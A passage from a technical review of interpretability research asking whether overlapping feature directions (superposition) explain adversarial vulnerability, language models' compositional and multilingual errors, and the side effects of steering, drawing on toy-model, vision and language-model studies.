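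For measuring entanglement in the sense of control, the remaining options are RAVEL, tests with a limited number of edits, and steering tests on several concepts. RAVEL needs a frozen-decoder control and a layer where trained SAEs score well above 0.5. It also cannot be checked against known features, because it requires a real language model. Even the scores Chanin recommends often failed to distinguish similar SAEs. When he compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, only 7 of 34 versions of the metrics reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

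The failure of SCR and TPP weakens earlier comparisons between SAEs, but it is not evidence that language models' features are more or less entangled than researchers thought. It also does not overturn every result in *SAEBench*, where Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL and on a measure of absorption that the audit did not cover.

The recovery failures support the view that much apparent entanglement comes from the method, since an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with almost entirely wrong directions. How often this happens in language models is unknown. TopK SAEs did far better than the other designs on artificial data, but on real activations their frozen versions also did nearly as well as the fully trained ones. Success on artificial data therefore does not guarantee that an SAE's directions are right in a language model.

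Intervention scores are also of limited use for explaining unreliable behaviour. RAVEL's Iso score and the selectivity score of Mueller and colleagues already count side effects, so they are better suited to measuring the outcome, with a separate score used to measure the proposed cause, which is overlap between directions.

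## Whether overlap explains adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong, although a person would still get it right. For example, an altered photo of a truck can look unchanged to us while the network labels it a car. Random changes of the same size usually have little effect on the network's output.

Researchers have several explanations for adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but don't survive small changes to the input. Another explanation is that tiny changes to many input values add up in any roughly linear network. The interference explanation is that the changes add up because features share directions.

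### How small changes add up

On ordinary inputs, a negative bias can filter out small interference, but an attacker can choose changes whose interference all points the same way.

Suppose a target feature's reading has a bias of −0.2, and the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 400 others. Changing each of the 400 by 0.01, up or down at random, typically shifts the reading by about 0.02, which the bias removes. If each change has the same sign as that feature's overlap with the target, the shift is 400 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.4, twice what the bias can remove. The total size of this change is 0.01 × √400 = 0.2. An attacker who applied all of it to the target feature would raise the reading by only 0.2, which the bias would cancel.

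Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that a false reading in one layer feeds into the next, so errors can build up through the network.

Overlap could explain adversarial examples under both views of overlap as a property of the network, because even if overlap is organised, an attack can produce combinations of features that never occur in natural data.

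### Vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy model with input changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. As they made the features sparser and superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable as one without superposition. Its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension.

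Such a high correlation is less surprising than it looks. For directions of length 1, a change of length ε can shift the tied reading of feature i by at most

ε √(Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²)

where the sum includes feature i itself. If n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the sum equals n/m. Before the bias and the ReLU, the largest squared error in a reading is therefore ε²n/m, which is proportional to the number of features per dimension. The attack in this experiment was also calculated from these dot products. The result mainly shows that the bias and the ReLU do not undo the effect.

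For their main results, Gorton and Lewis used a more general attack that follows the gradient of the model's error. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dipped where the model's features formed opposite pairs. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as on how many there are per dimension.

These experiments changed the overlap by changing how sparse the features were, which also changed the data. Gorton and Lewis therefore tested the reverse direction too, using adversarial training. Half of the training loss came from attacked inputs, and they kept the data's sparsity the same. The resulting models had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models they compared in detail, average interference was about half as large after adversarial training. Many of these models were also more robust than their number of features per dimension would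 suggest.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarially trained models reduce superposition by dropping features. He trained toy models on 30 strong features, with values of up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values of up to 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tested, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, ordinary training made it drop none.

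Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which would make the two explanations compatible. But his attacks could change an input by a total of about 1, several times the largest value of a weak feature. Attacks of that size could have overwhelmed the weak features even without overlap, so the experiment does not show that interference made these features vulnerable.

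### Reconstruction error in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis looked for the same effect in ResNet18, a larger network that classifies images, using versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Because the network's true features are unknown, they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. They reasoned that more superposition means more features to model and more of them active at once, which both make reconstruction harder. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better.

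Attacked images also activated more latents than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under an attack with many small steps, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. The interference account predicts this increase, but unusual images might activate more latents for other reasons, and the comparison had no random-noise control.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower the reconstruction error. But robust networks may have activations that vary mostly along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of how much their features overlap. The experiment also tests only whether robustness affects superposition, since Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changed.

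### Why the best attack follows two readout directions

The most detailed test avoids SAEs by using the final layer of a classifier, where the weights give a readout direction for each class. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on inputs containing evidence for several classes. Each network had to identify the class with the largest total after passing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because the correct answer depends only on these totals, the researchers could recompute it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

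The network computes the activation h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where xᵢ is an input value and vᵢ its direction. The score of class c is w_c·h. To change the answer from class a to class b, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores, (w_b − w_a)·h. Changing input i by δᵢ raises it by

δᵢ × vᵢ·(w_b − w_a)

For a fixed total size of change, the sum of these effects is largest when each δᵢ is proportional to its multiplier, vᵢ·(w_b − w_a). The best attack is therefore proportional to the difference between the two readout directions, mapped back to the inputs.

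In the trained networks, the inputs for a class pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's readout. If all class directions were at right angles to each other, the best attack would change only the evidence for classes a and b. When the directions overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

An example from the paper shows that the signs of the overlaps affect vulnerability to attack. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has the direction (0, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its multiplier in an attack from class 1 to class 2 is 0, so changing the evidence for class 3 has no effect on the attack. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), its multiplier is −1.41, so removing evidence for it helps the attack. A change of the same size then moves the score difference 1.41 times as far as in the first arrangement. Coherence and feature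 capacity don't depend on the signs, so they are the same for both arrangements and neither could be used to detect the difference in vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by a standard search algorithm. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions gave about 0. Adding a ReLU and biases to the output hardly changed the results for the two larger networks.

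This agreement alone does not show that overlap causes the vulnerability. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula holds for any linear network of this kind, including one whose classes are all at right angles. The experiments that changed the overlap are better evidence.

### Changing the overlap

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which the formula may explain. Rotating all of a network's directions together doesn't change their dot products, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

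To vary how similar the arrangements were, Stevinson and colleagues changed the correlations in the training data:

| Training data | Similarity of arrangements between networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent classes | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes that occur in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes correlated in a cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity is the correlation between two networks' tables of cosine similarities, here for six classes in two dimensions. With independent data, many arrangements work equally well, and each network ends up with its own. Correlations in the data rule out most of these arrangements. Paired classes ended up at right angles, whereas related words such as "December" and "Christmas" had similar directions in the bag-of-words experiments, presumably because a classifier has to tell the paired classes apart.

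The researchers also removed the overlap by giving the layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The network then learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also tried forcing only one class's direction to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

Between these extremes, accuracy under attack fell as more classes shared each dimension:

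| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving along a row also adds classes, which gives an attacker more wrong classes to target. The added classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions was far more robust than the one with eight classes in two. But those two networks also differ in width. No experiment here changed the angles while keeping the number of classes and the width fixed.

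### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the final one. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly it pushed the image towards each class. They correlated these values with the effects predicted from the overlaps in the final layer, leaving out the original class and the attack's target class. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

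| Dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted effects | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation was strongest where the classes overlapped most. The same trend appeared on three other image sets and in two other architectures. It also appeared without a narrow layer when the researchers used strong weight decay, which concentrated the activations in a few dimensions.

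Part of this trend comes from the measurement method. Both sets of values depend on the same readout directions, and when those directions are nearly at right angles, the predicted effects on other classes are close to zero, so there is little to correlate. The correlation describes which other classes an attack affects, not how easily the attack succeeds.

The last column is a problem for a strong version of the interference account. Average overlap fell to a fifth of its original value, yet accuracy under attack barely rose, and it fell from about 20% to 15% as a share of accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise along with accuracy on clean images, and Stevinson and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the vulnerability is not just a result of limited capacity. But removing most of the overlap in the final layer did not make the network robust. Overlap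 in earlier layers could be responsible, as could something unrelated to overlap. The attack may also have been strong enough to hide a difference that a weaker one would reveal.

### When adversarial training adds features

If overlap causes vulnerability and training a network to resist attacks removes that overlap, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this with their effective feature count, which measures how widely activity is spread over SAE latents. They trained several kinds of image classifier against attacks of increasing strength, on tasks with two to ten classes.

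Adversarial training raised the count to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten. Increasing the network's width had the opposite effect to increasing the number of classes. In networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons, adversarial training lowered the count on every task, while with 512 neurons it raised the count even for ten classes.

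Bereska and colleagues attribute this to how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with ample capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, but one with too little has to give up features, as the interference account predicts. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the feature count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones. The late increase disappeared when they narrowed the network to a quarter of its width.

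The explanation does not account for all of the results. In some networks, moderate adversarial training raised the count, and stronger training lowered it below its starting level. Some networks trained on two classes had lower counts than those trained on three.

### Different networks or different measures?

Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in robust versions of ResNet18, while Bereska and colleagues found more effective features in the late layers of the same architecture. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues used a dataset with ten. By the reasoning of Bereska and colleagues, capacity would be scarcer on ImageNet and the number of features should fall, so both results could be right.

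The two measures can also disagree about a single layer. Suppose a layer with three neurons has five features, one with 80% of the total activity and four with 5% each. The effective feature count is 2.2. If adversarial training makes the network drop two features, store the other three at right angles and use them equally, the overlap disappears, but the count rises to 3 because activity is spread more evenly. An SAE would probably reconstruct the new activations with less error.

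Reconstruction error can fall even when overlap stays the same. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 small with and without attacks on its token embeddings. An SAE reconstructed the activations of the model trained with attacks with 2.65% less error. Across seven models, stronger adversarial training also made the variance of the activations fall off faster from one direction to the next. Elimadi takes this as further evidence of simpler representations. But the faster fall-off could also have lowered the reconstruction error without any change in overlap, as may have happened in ResNet18.

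The choice of inputs may also matter, because Bereska and colleagues combined clean and attacked inputs when they estimated how the count changed. Attacked images can activate many more latents than clean ones, and in their networks the gap between the two kinds of input ranged from negligible to substantial.

Neither group reports both measures for the same adversarially trained networks, so the disagreement could come from the networks, the measures or both. A useful first test would be to apply both measures to adversarially trained toy models, where the overlap is known.

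Even if the higher feature count were accurate, it would not refute the interference account, because an attack depends on the overlaps that affect a particular decision, and a network could add features that do not interfere with that decision. The results do count against the simpler claim that a network with more superposition is always easier to attack.

### Sufficient, but perhaps neither necessary nor common

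The toy experiments show that overlap is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. Increasing the overlap made attacks easier, and removing it stopped them. The arrangement of the feature directions also predicted which input changes would fool the network. These networks had known features, so sparse autoencoder errors cannot explain the results.

Adversarial examples can in principle arise without overlap. Suppose a network has just one feature, which it reads by giving each of 10,000 pixels a weight of 0.01. Raising every pixel by 0.01 raises the reading by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, with no other feature to interfere. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that overlap is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and suggest that it may matter most when capacity is limited and be secondary elsewhere.

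No one knows how many adversarial examples in ordinary networks come from overlap. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that overlap is the main cause, but the vision transformer results give this little support. To find out, researchers would have to change the overlap in a full-sized network without changing its task or capacity, then measure its robustness. Miller and colleagues ask whether making features more nearly orthogonal would reduce adversarial vulnerability, but they leave the question open.

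### What remains unknown about language models

Overlap is unavoidable in at least one part of a language model. Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens using a 4,096-dimensional activation, so the tokens' readout directions cannot all be at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that their mechanism also operates in large models. They reason that the number of useful features grows along with the space to store them.

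Elimadi's experiment comes closest to testing whether overlap explains adversarial examples. Adversarial training cut the increase in GPT-2 small's loss under attack from 1.64 to 0.36, while its accuracy at choosing between two names stayed above 99%. On that task, 26% fewer SAE latents were active. This fits the interference account, but the experiment has the same limits as the ResNet18 one, because Elimadi changed the model's robustness and used an SAE to look for signs of reduced superposition. GPT-2 small is also very small by current standards.

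The attacks also differed from those a deployed language model faces. Elimadi changed token embeddings by small continuous amounts, which no typed text can do. Someone attacking a chatbot has to choose whole words, and replacing even one can move the activation a long way and change the meaning of the prompt. Such an attack might work through interference, or it might activate features that are read correctly but lead to a bad response. To distinguish these, researchers would have to trace a successful text attack to the features it activates and check whether the false readings match the overlaps between the features' directions.

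## Whether overlap predicts a language model's ordinary mistakes

Language models also make mistakes on inputs that nobody has tampered with. If interference causes some of these mistakes, a model should fail more often on inputs that combine features with overlapping directions. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by trying to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong. For example, a model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but fail to give the birth year of the author of *1984*. The predictions used the model's activations for the two simpler questions, without running it on the combined one.

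### The compositional interference score

Compositional interference (CI) starts from one or more vectors for each concept in the combination. For s vectors in total, a₁ to aₛ,

CI = maxᵢ (1/s) Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where the sum runs over every vector j other than i. To compute it, add up each vector's absolute cosine similarities with the others, divide by s, and take the largest result. Suppose that the first of three vectors has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 with the other two, which are at right angles. The totals are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so CI is 0.9/3 = 0.3. With only two vectors, CI is half their absolute cosine similarity and cannot exceed 0.5. Coherence, by contrast, depends on the most similar pair in the whole layer, even if no task ever combines those two features.

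Lu and colleagues expect CI to predict errors because activations contain noise and a model's readouts are probably imperfect. Both make overlapping features harder to read separately. They proved that if feature values lie between −1 and 1 and each readout vector differs from the ideal one by at most η, the extra error in any reading is at most ηk‖A‖. In this limit, k is the number of active features, and ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are their directions. For two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c, ‖A‖ equals √(1 + |c|). It rises from 1 at right angles to 1.41 for parallel directions, so overlap between two features raises the limit by at most 41%. The actual error could be far below the limit, so only experiments can show whether CI predicts mistakes.

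### Why the activations need centring

The researchers did not know the model's features, so they used whole activations as concept vectors instead. These activations cluster by prompt type and subject, and activations in the same cluster share a large component that has little to do with the particular concept. To remove it, they subtracted the cluster's average from each activation.

Suppose two questions have the activations (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0.6, 0.8), and their cluster's average is (4, 0, 0). The raw vectors have a cosine similarity of 16.6/17 = 0.98, which gives a CI of 0.49. Centring turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a CI of 0.30. If the second activation were (4, 0, 1) instead, the CI would be 0.47 before centring and 0 after it. Without centring, the shared component hides most of the difference between the two cases.

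Centring reversed one of the study's main results. On two-hop questions like the one about Orwell, the correlation between CI and correct answers in Llama-3.2-3B was −0.21 with centring and +0.18 without it. Even without centring, a higher CI went with more errors within each pair of clusters. But the pairs differed in typical CI and accuracy, which hid this trend when the researchers pooled all the questions. They identified this model's clusters by looking at a plot of the activations. For other models they used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points automatically, and the predictions still worked, so the result does not depend on choosing clusters by eye.

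### Commands in an artificial language

The first experiments used SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a model must turn into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained transformers with 8, 12, 32 or 64 dimensions on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, always with 100,000 training examples in total. They represented each word by its average activation over the training commands that contained it, then computed CI for new commands.

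To test the predictions, they ranked the new commands from highest CI to lowest. At each point in the list, precision is the proportion of commands so far that the model got wrong, and recall is the proportion of all its errors found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A random order gives a PR-AUC equal to the model's failure rate, and a perfect order gives 1. The table shows some of the results.

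| Dimensions | Commands covered in training | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.234 | 0.257 |
| 12 | 4% | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| 64 | 4% | 0.209 | 0.319 |
| 64 | 16% | 0.015 | 0.076 |

CI beat a random order in all 11 settings for which the paper gives these figures. The paper omits models with accuracy below 20% or above 99% because they have too few successes or failures to rank.

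Comparing commands with the same number of concepts helps separate the effect of CI from that of length, since longer commands are harder and contain more words. The trend mostly persisted in this comparison. It was weakest for commands with two concepts, where many errors came from confusing operators, such as turning "jump twice" into three jumps.

In 11 of 13 settings, CI correlated more strongly with correctness than did the frequency of a command's words in the training data or how often those words occurred together. Commands whose words often occurred together were slightly more likely to fail, possibly because the most common words appear in the longest commands. The cost view instead predicts more errors for rare combinations.

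Another control used 75 models with 32 dimensions that differed only in their random seeds. If CI reflects each model's own geometry, a model's own CI ranking should predict its errors better than the other models' rankings do. On average, a model's own ranking beat about 41 of the other 74, compared with 37 expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant but small, so most of what CI predicts here seems to come from something the models share, such as their training data.

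### Two-hop questions

For language models, Lu and colleagues used 26 sets of two-hop questions and kept only the questions where the model answered both parts correctly. They took the activation at the last token of each part, which gave two concept vectors per question.

| Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC | Correlation of CI with correctness, per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
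| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |

The PR-AUC is about 41% of the way from a random order to a perfect one for Llama-3.2-3B, and about 23–24% of the way for the other two models.

The paper also reports a much stronger correlation of −0.855 between CI and accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B. That figure comes from sorting the questions into bins by CI and comparing the bins' average accuracies, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. (The appendix gives 0.885, with the bins ordered from high CI to low.)

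Binning can make a correlation much stronger. For example, if accuracy rose in equal steps from 8% in the tenth of questions with the highest CI to 35% in the tenth with the lowest, the correlation between CI rank and accuracy over the ten bins would be exactly −1. Over individual questions, the correlation between a question's bin and its correctness would be only −0.21, the same as the measured value. At that size, CI accounts for about 4% of the variation in correctness. CI can therefore help researchers choose a difficult set of test questions, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will answer a given question correctly.

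In OLMo and Qwen, accuracy did not rise steadily within the 10% of questions with the highest CI. Lu and colleagues suggest that interference between the most similar concepts may be constructive. If so, CI would overstate the risk for some of the combinations with the highest CI, because it uses absolute values and cannot distinguish helpful from harmful overlap.

### Facts in other languages

The third task was to recall facts in ten languages other than English. A model might complete "the capital of Spain is" correctly but fail on the same sentence in Spanish. Lu and colleagues treated this task as combining a fact with a language. They represented the fact by the model's activation for the English sentence. They represented the language by a set of perpendicular directions that captured 99% of the size of the model's activations on ordinary text in that language.

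Because the language directions don't overlap with each other, CI is the sum of the fact's absolute cosine similarities with them, divided by the total number of vectors. CI therefore depends on how the overlap is spread across the language directions. With two language directions, a fact vector along one of them has a CI of 1/3 = 0.33, and a fact vector halfway between them has a CI of 1.41/3 = 0.47, even though both vectors lie entirely within the language's plane.

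The table shows some of the stronger and weaker results.

| Model | Language | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dutch | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Korean | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Llama-2-7B | Japanese | 0.398 | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Spanish | 0.243 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chinese | 0.237 | 0.226 |

CI beat a random order for all ten languages in Llama-3.2-3B. In the other two models, it beat a random order for 19 of the 20 model-language combinations, 18 of them significantly. The exception was Chinese in Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese data, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese without going through an English-centred representation. In that case, the overlap between the English fact and the Chinese directions would not matter. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not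 test how Qwen retrieves these facts.

CI was less reliable for predicting which topics, such as national capitals, would be difficult for a model in a given language. On held-out facts for Llama-3.2-3B, CI's correlation with average accuracy was negative in nine languages but significant in only five. It was slightly positive for Vietnamese.

### Could something other than overlap explain the predictions?

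A whole activation contains much more than the feature of interest. The activation at the end of "author of *1984*" probably represents George Orwell as the likely answer, and the activation for "birth year of George Orwell" represents him too. Their cosine similarity could be high because of this shared content, even if no different features overlap. The parts that affect the answer may also be small, as they were in the Jacobian lens experiments.

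The controls for training frequency also apply only to SCAN, because counting how often facts occur in a language model's training data is usually impractical. A model may know an obscure fact well enough to answer a direct question but not well enough to use it in a longer one. If obscure facts also have similar activations, CI would predict errors that obscurity caused. Keeping only questions whose parts the model answers correctly excludes errors caused by missing facts, but not errors caused by facts the model knows weakly. With this filter, the results also don't cover mistakes on simple questions.

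The choice of layer is less of a problem. Lu and colleagues chose it using 10% of the examples and tested the predictions on the rest, so this should not inflate the results. The best layers were usually near the middle of the network. But choosing a layer requires knowing how the model did on some combined questions, so the method can predict results for untested combinations only after some others have been tested.

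None of these experiments changed the angle between two concepts' directions inside a trained model, so the evidence is correlational.

### Which facts a small transformer confuses

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) examines individual errors in small transformers that have to return the right attribute for a subject and a relation, such as a person's birthplace, from 4,096 possible answers. In models with 24, 32 or 48 dimensions, 84–89% of errors were of a kind the study's theory predicted. In almost all of these, the model gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as the person's employer instead of their birthplace. A wrong answer picked at random would fit this pattern only 0.37% of the time.

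The models' probabilities suggest that the stored answers interfered with each other. The model with 48 dimensions gave the correct answer an average probability of 36% and the same subject's other attributes a combined 34%. When it was wrong, the correct answer typically ranked third.

The study also compared models that learned their embeddings with models whose embeddings were fixed during training. At the same accuracy of about 57%, mixing up relations accounted for 84% of errors with learned embeddings and only 10% with fixed ones. The learned geometry therefore affected which mistakes the models made, but because the comparison held accuracy constant, it does not show that this geometry caused more mistakes overall. Subjects with similar embeddings accounted for few of the errors, so a simple measure of similarity between subjects would not have predicted most of them.

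### Shared neurons in a vision-language model

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) looks for a link between shared neurons and errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can fail to connect a property to the right object. For example, given the text "a green square" and an image of a red square and a green circle, it responded to both shapes.

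Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues made 500 images of simple objects with 16 features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each neuron, they took the 30 images that activated it most and computed each feature's share of all feature occurrences in those images. They then took the 1,000 most selective neurons and scored each pair of features by adding the two features' shares across these neurons. They counted an image as misclassified if its embedding was closest to the average embedding of a wrong feature. Pairs with higher scores had higher misclassification rates, though the researchers describe the correlation as weak.

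A more serious problem is that the score does not measure whether two features share neurons. If one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares, the score for red and square is 1 + 1 = 2. If both neurons respond equally to red and squares, the score is still (0.5 + 0.5) + (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. A high score means only that the selective neurons often respond to at least one of the two features, so the correlation is not evidence that sharing neurons causes errors. In addition, the misclassification rate measures confusion between features, not whether CLIP attaches a colour to the right shape.

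### Splitting neurons

Better evidence about cause and effect comes from changing the network. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, reduced the sharing of neurons without increasing the number of non-zero weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small network until it has nearly finished learning.
2. Replace each neuron with two or more copies, and divide the original neuron's inputs among them so that no input goes to more than one copy.
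3. Copy the output weights too, then remove the smallest weights until the number of non-zero weights is back to its original value.
4. Train the new network further, and compare it with the original after the same total amount of training.

In one task, a network with eight neurons received 32 inputs in eight groups of four, and had to detect whether all four inputs in any group were on. Each group counts as a feature. The original network was 78.7% accurate. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when the inputs in each group stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

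Random splits help because a neuron with fewer inputs is less likely to receive two complete groups. By Kong and colleagues' approximation, splitting each neuron in two reduces the expected number of these collisions by a factor of 2⁷ = 128. But random splits can also break up groups, which may explain the lower accuracy. With eight original neurons, there is roughly a 40% chance that no copy receives all four inputs of a given group.

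Total feature capacity, which could be at most 8, also rose in networks of this size, from 3.9 to 7.0 with grouped splits and to 6.8 with random ones. The average cosine similarity between neurons' weights fell from 0.29 to 0.15 with grouped splits and to 0.17 with random ones. Part of that fall would happen whatever the network learned, because copies of the same neuron share no inputs and their input weights are therefore at right angles.

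For images, whose true features are unknown, the researchers estimated groups from the network's weights. The table gives accuracies for classifying images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using CLIP's embeddings.

| Original neurons | Original network | Grouped splits | Random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
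| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |

The gains were largest in the narrowest networks, as the interference account predicts. But random splits did as well as grouped ones, so either the estimated groups were wrong or the grouping did not matter. The gains could also come from the extra neurons. Kong and colleagues tested this by giving the copies random inputs that could overlap, while keeping the numbers of neurons and non-zero weights the same. These networks generally did worse than those with separate inputs, so extra neurons alone do not explain the gains. However, some inputs in this control may have reached no copy, which could also have lowered accuracy.

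Shi and colleagues note that the method changes both the architecture and the sparsity of the weights. The results therefore show that reallocating weights to reduce sharing can improve a narrow network, but not how much of the improvement comes from lower interference. The experiments included no transformers, and the gains nearly disappeared once the networks were wide enough for the task.

### Hallucination, calibration and inconsistency

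No published study appears to have directly tested whether feature overlap predicts a trained language model's hallucinations or its calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy). Several studies describe internal signs of factual errors that interference could produce, but they do not measure overlap.

*HalluSAE* (2026) found sparse autoencoder latents that were strongly active only when a model hallucinated. Some were active when the model gave wrong numbers, and others when it substituted one name for another. *Ghost Tracks* gives preliminary evidence that one latent tends to dominate when a model's output is factual, while several compete when it hallucinates. The competing latents could have overlapping directions, but their directions could also be at right angles and represent two answers to which the model assigns equal probability.

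Other factual errors occur when a model fails to retrieve knowledge it has. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimated that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts it tested. The models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly and 11–12% when they could reason first. Interference between stored facts could cause such failures, as it seems to in the small transformers that confused relations, but so could a prompt that does not activate the right fact.

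Comparing whole models, Liu and colleagues linked lower overlap in the output head to lower loss, but loss is averaged over all tokens, so it does not show which answers will be wrong. The multilingual experiment is the closest evidence on inconsistency, since a model that gets a fact right in English but wrong in Korean is inconsistent. Higher CI usually went with more inconsistency in that experiment, but CI compares whole activations and may not measure the overlap between features.

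## Whether overlap explains the side effects of steering and fine-tuning

If feature directions overlap, steering a model along one of them should change its other features too. The interference account also predicts the size of each side effect. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. If this training strengthens one feature, it may also strengthen features with similar directions.

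### How steering spreads to other features

Suppose someone steers a model by adding a vector of length 4 in the direction of feature 1. Three other features have cosine similarities of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 with feature 1, and each feature's value is the projection of the activation onto that feature's direction. Steering then changes their values by 4 × 0.5 = 2, 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2.

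If none of the three features was active and each readout has a bias of −0.5, the readings after the ReLU are 1.5, 0 and 0, so only the first is false. If the third feature was active with a value of 1.5, its estimate falls from 1 to 0, so steering has switched it off. Doubling the steering strength would also give the second feature a false reading of 0.3. Steering should barely affect unrelated features, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, which shifts a reading by only 0.06.

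This calculation leads to two testable predictions. Side effects should grow with the cosine similarity between two directions, and they should be symmetric, because that similarity is the same whichever direction a researcher steers.

Side effects can have causes other than overlap. Later layers may compute one feature from another, as may happen with a city's country and language. Strong steering can also push activations outside their normal range. Cassano and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, studied methods that erase a concept from an image generator by turning down SAE latents. At a typical strength, 45–100% of the activations had abnormal lengths, and 43–61% of the images had visible artifacts, compared with 1–2% for the unmodified generators. For one method, using the latents only to locate the concept and then replacing those parts of the image cut the artifact rate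 from 57% to 16%. The latents had located the concept well enough, so the damage came mainly from how the method changed the activations.

### Semantic directions in word embeddings

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested whether cosine similarity predicts side effects in the embedding matrix, which holds a language model's starting vector for each token. They built 28 semantic directions, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. For each, they took ten pairs of words with opposite meanings, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the results.

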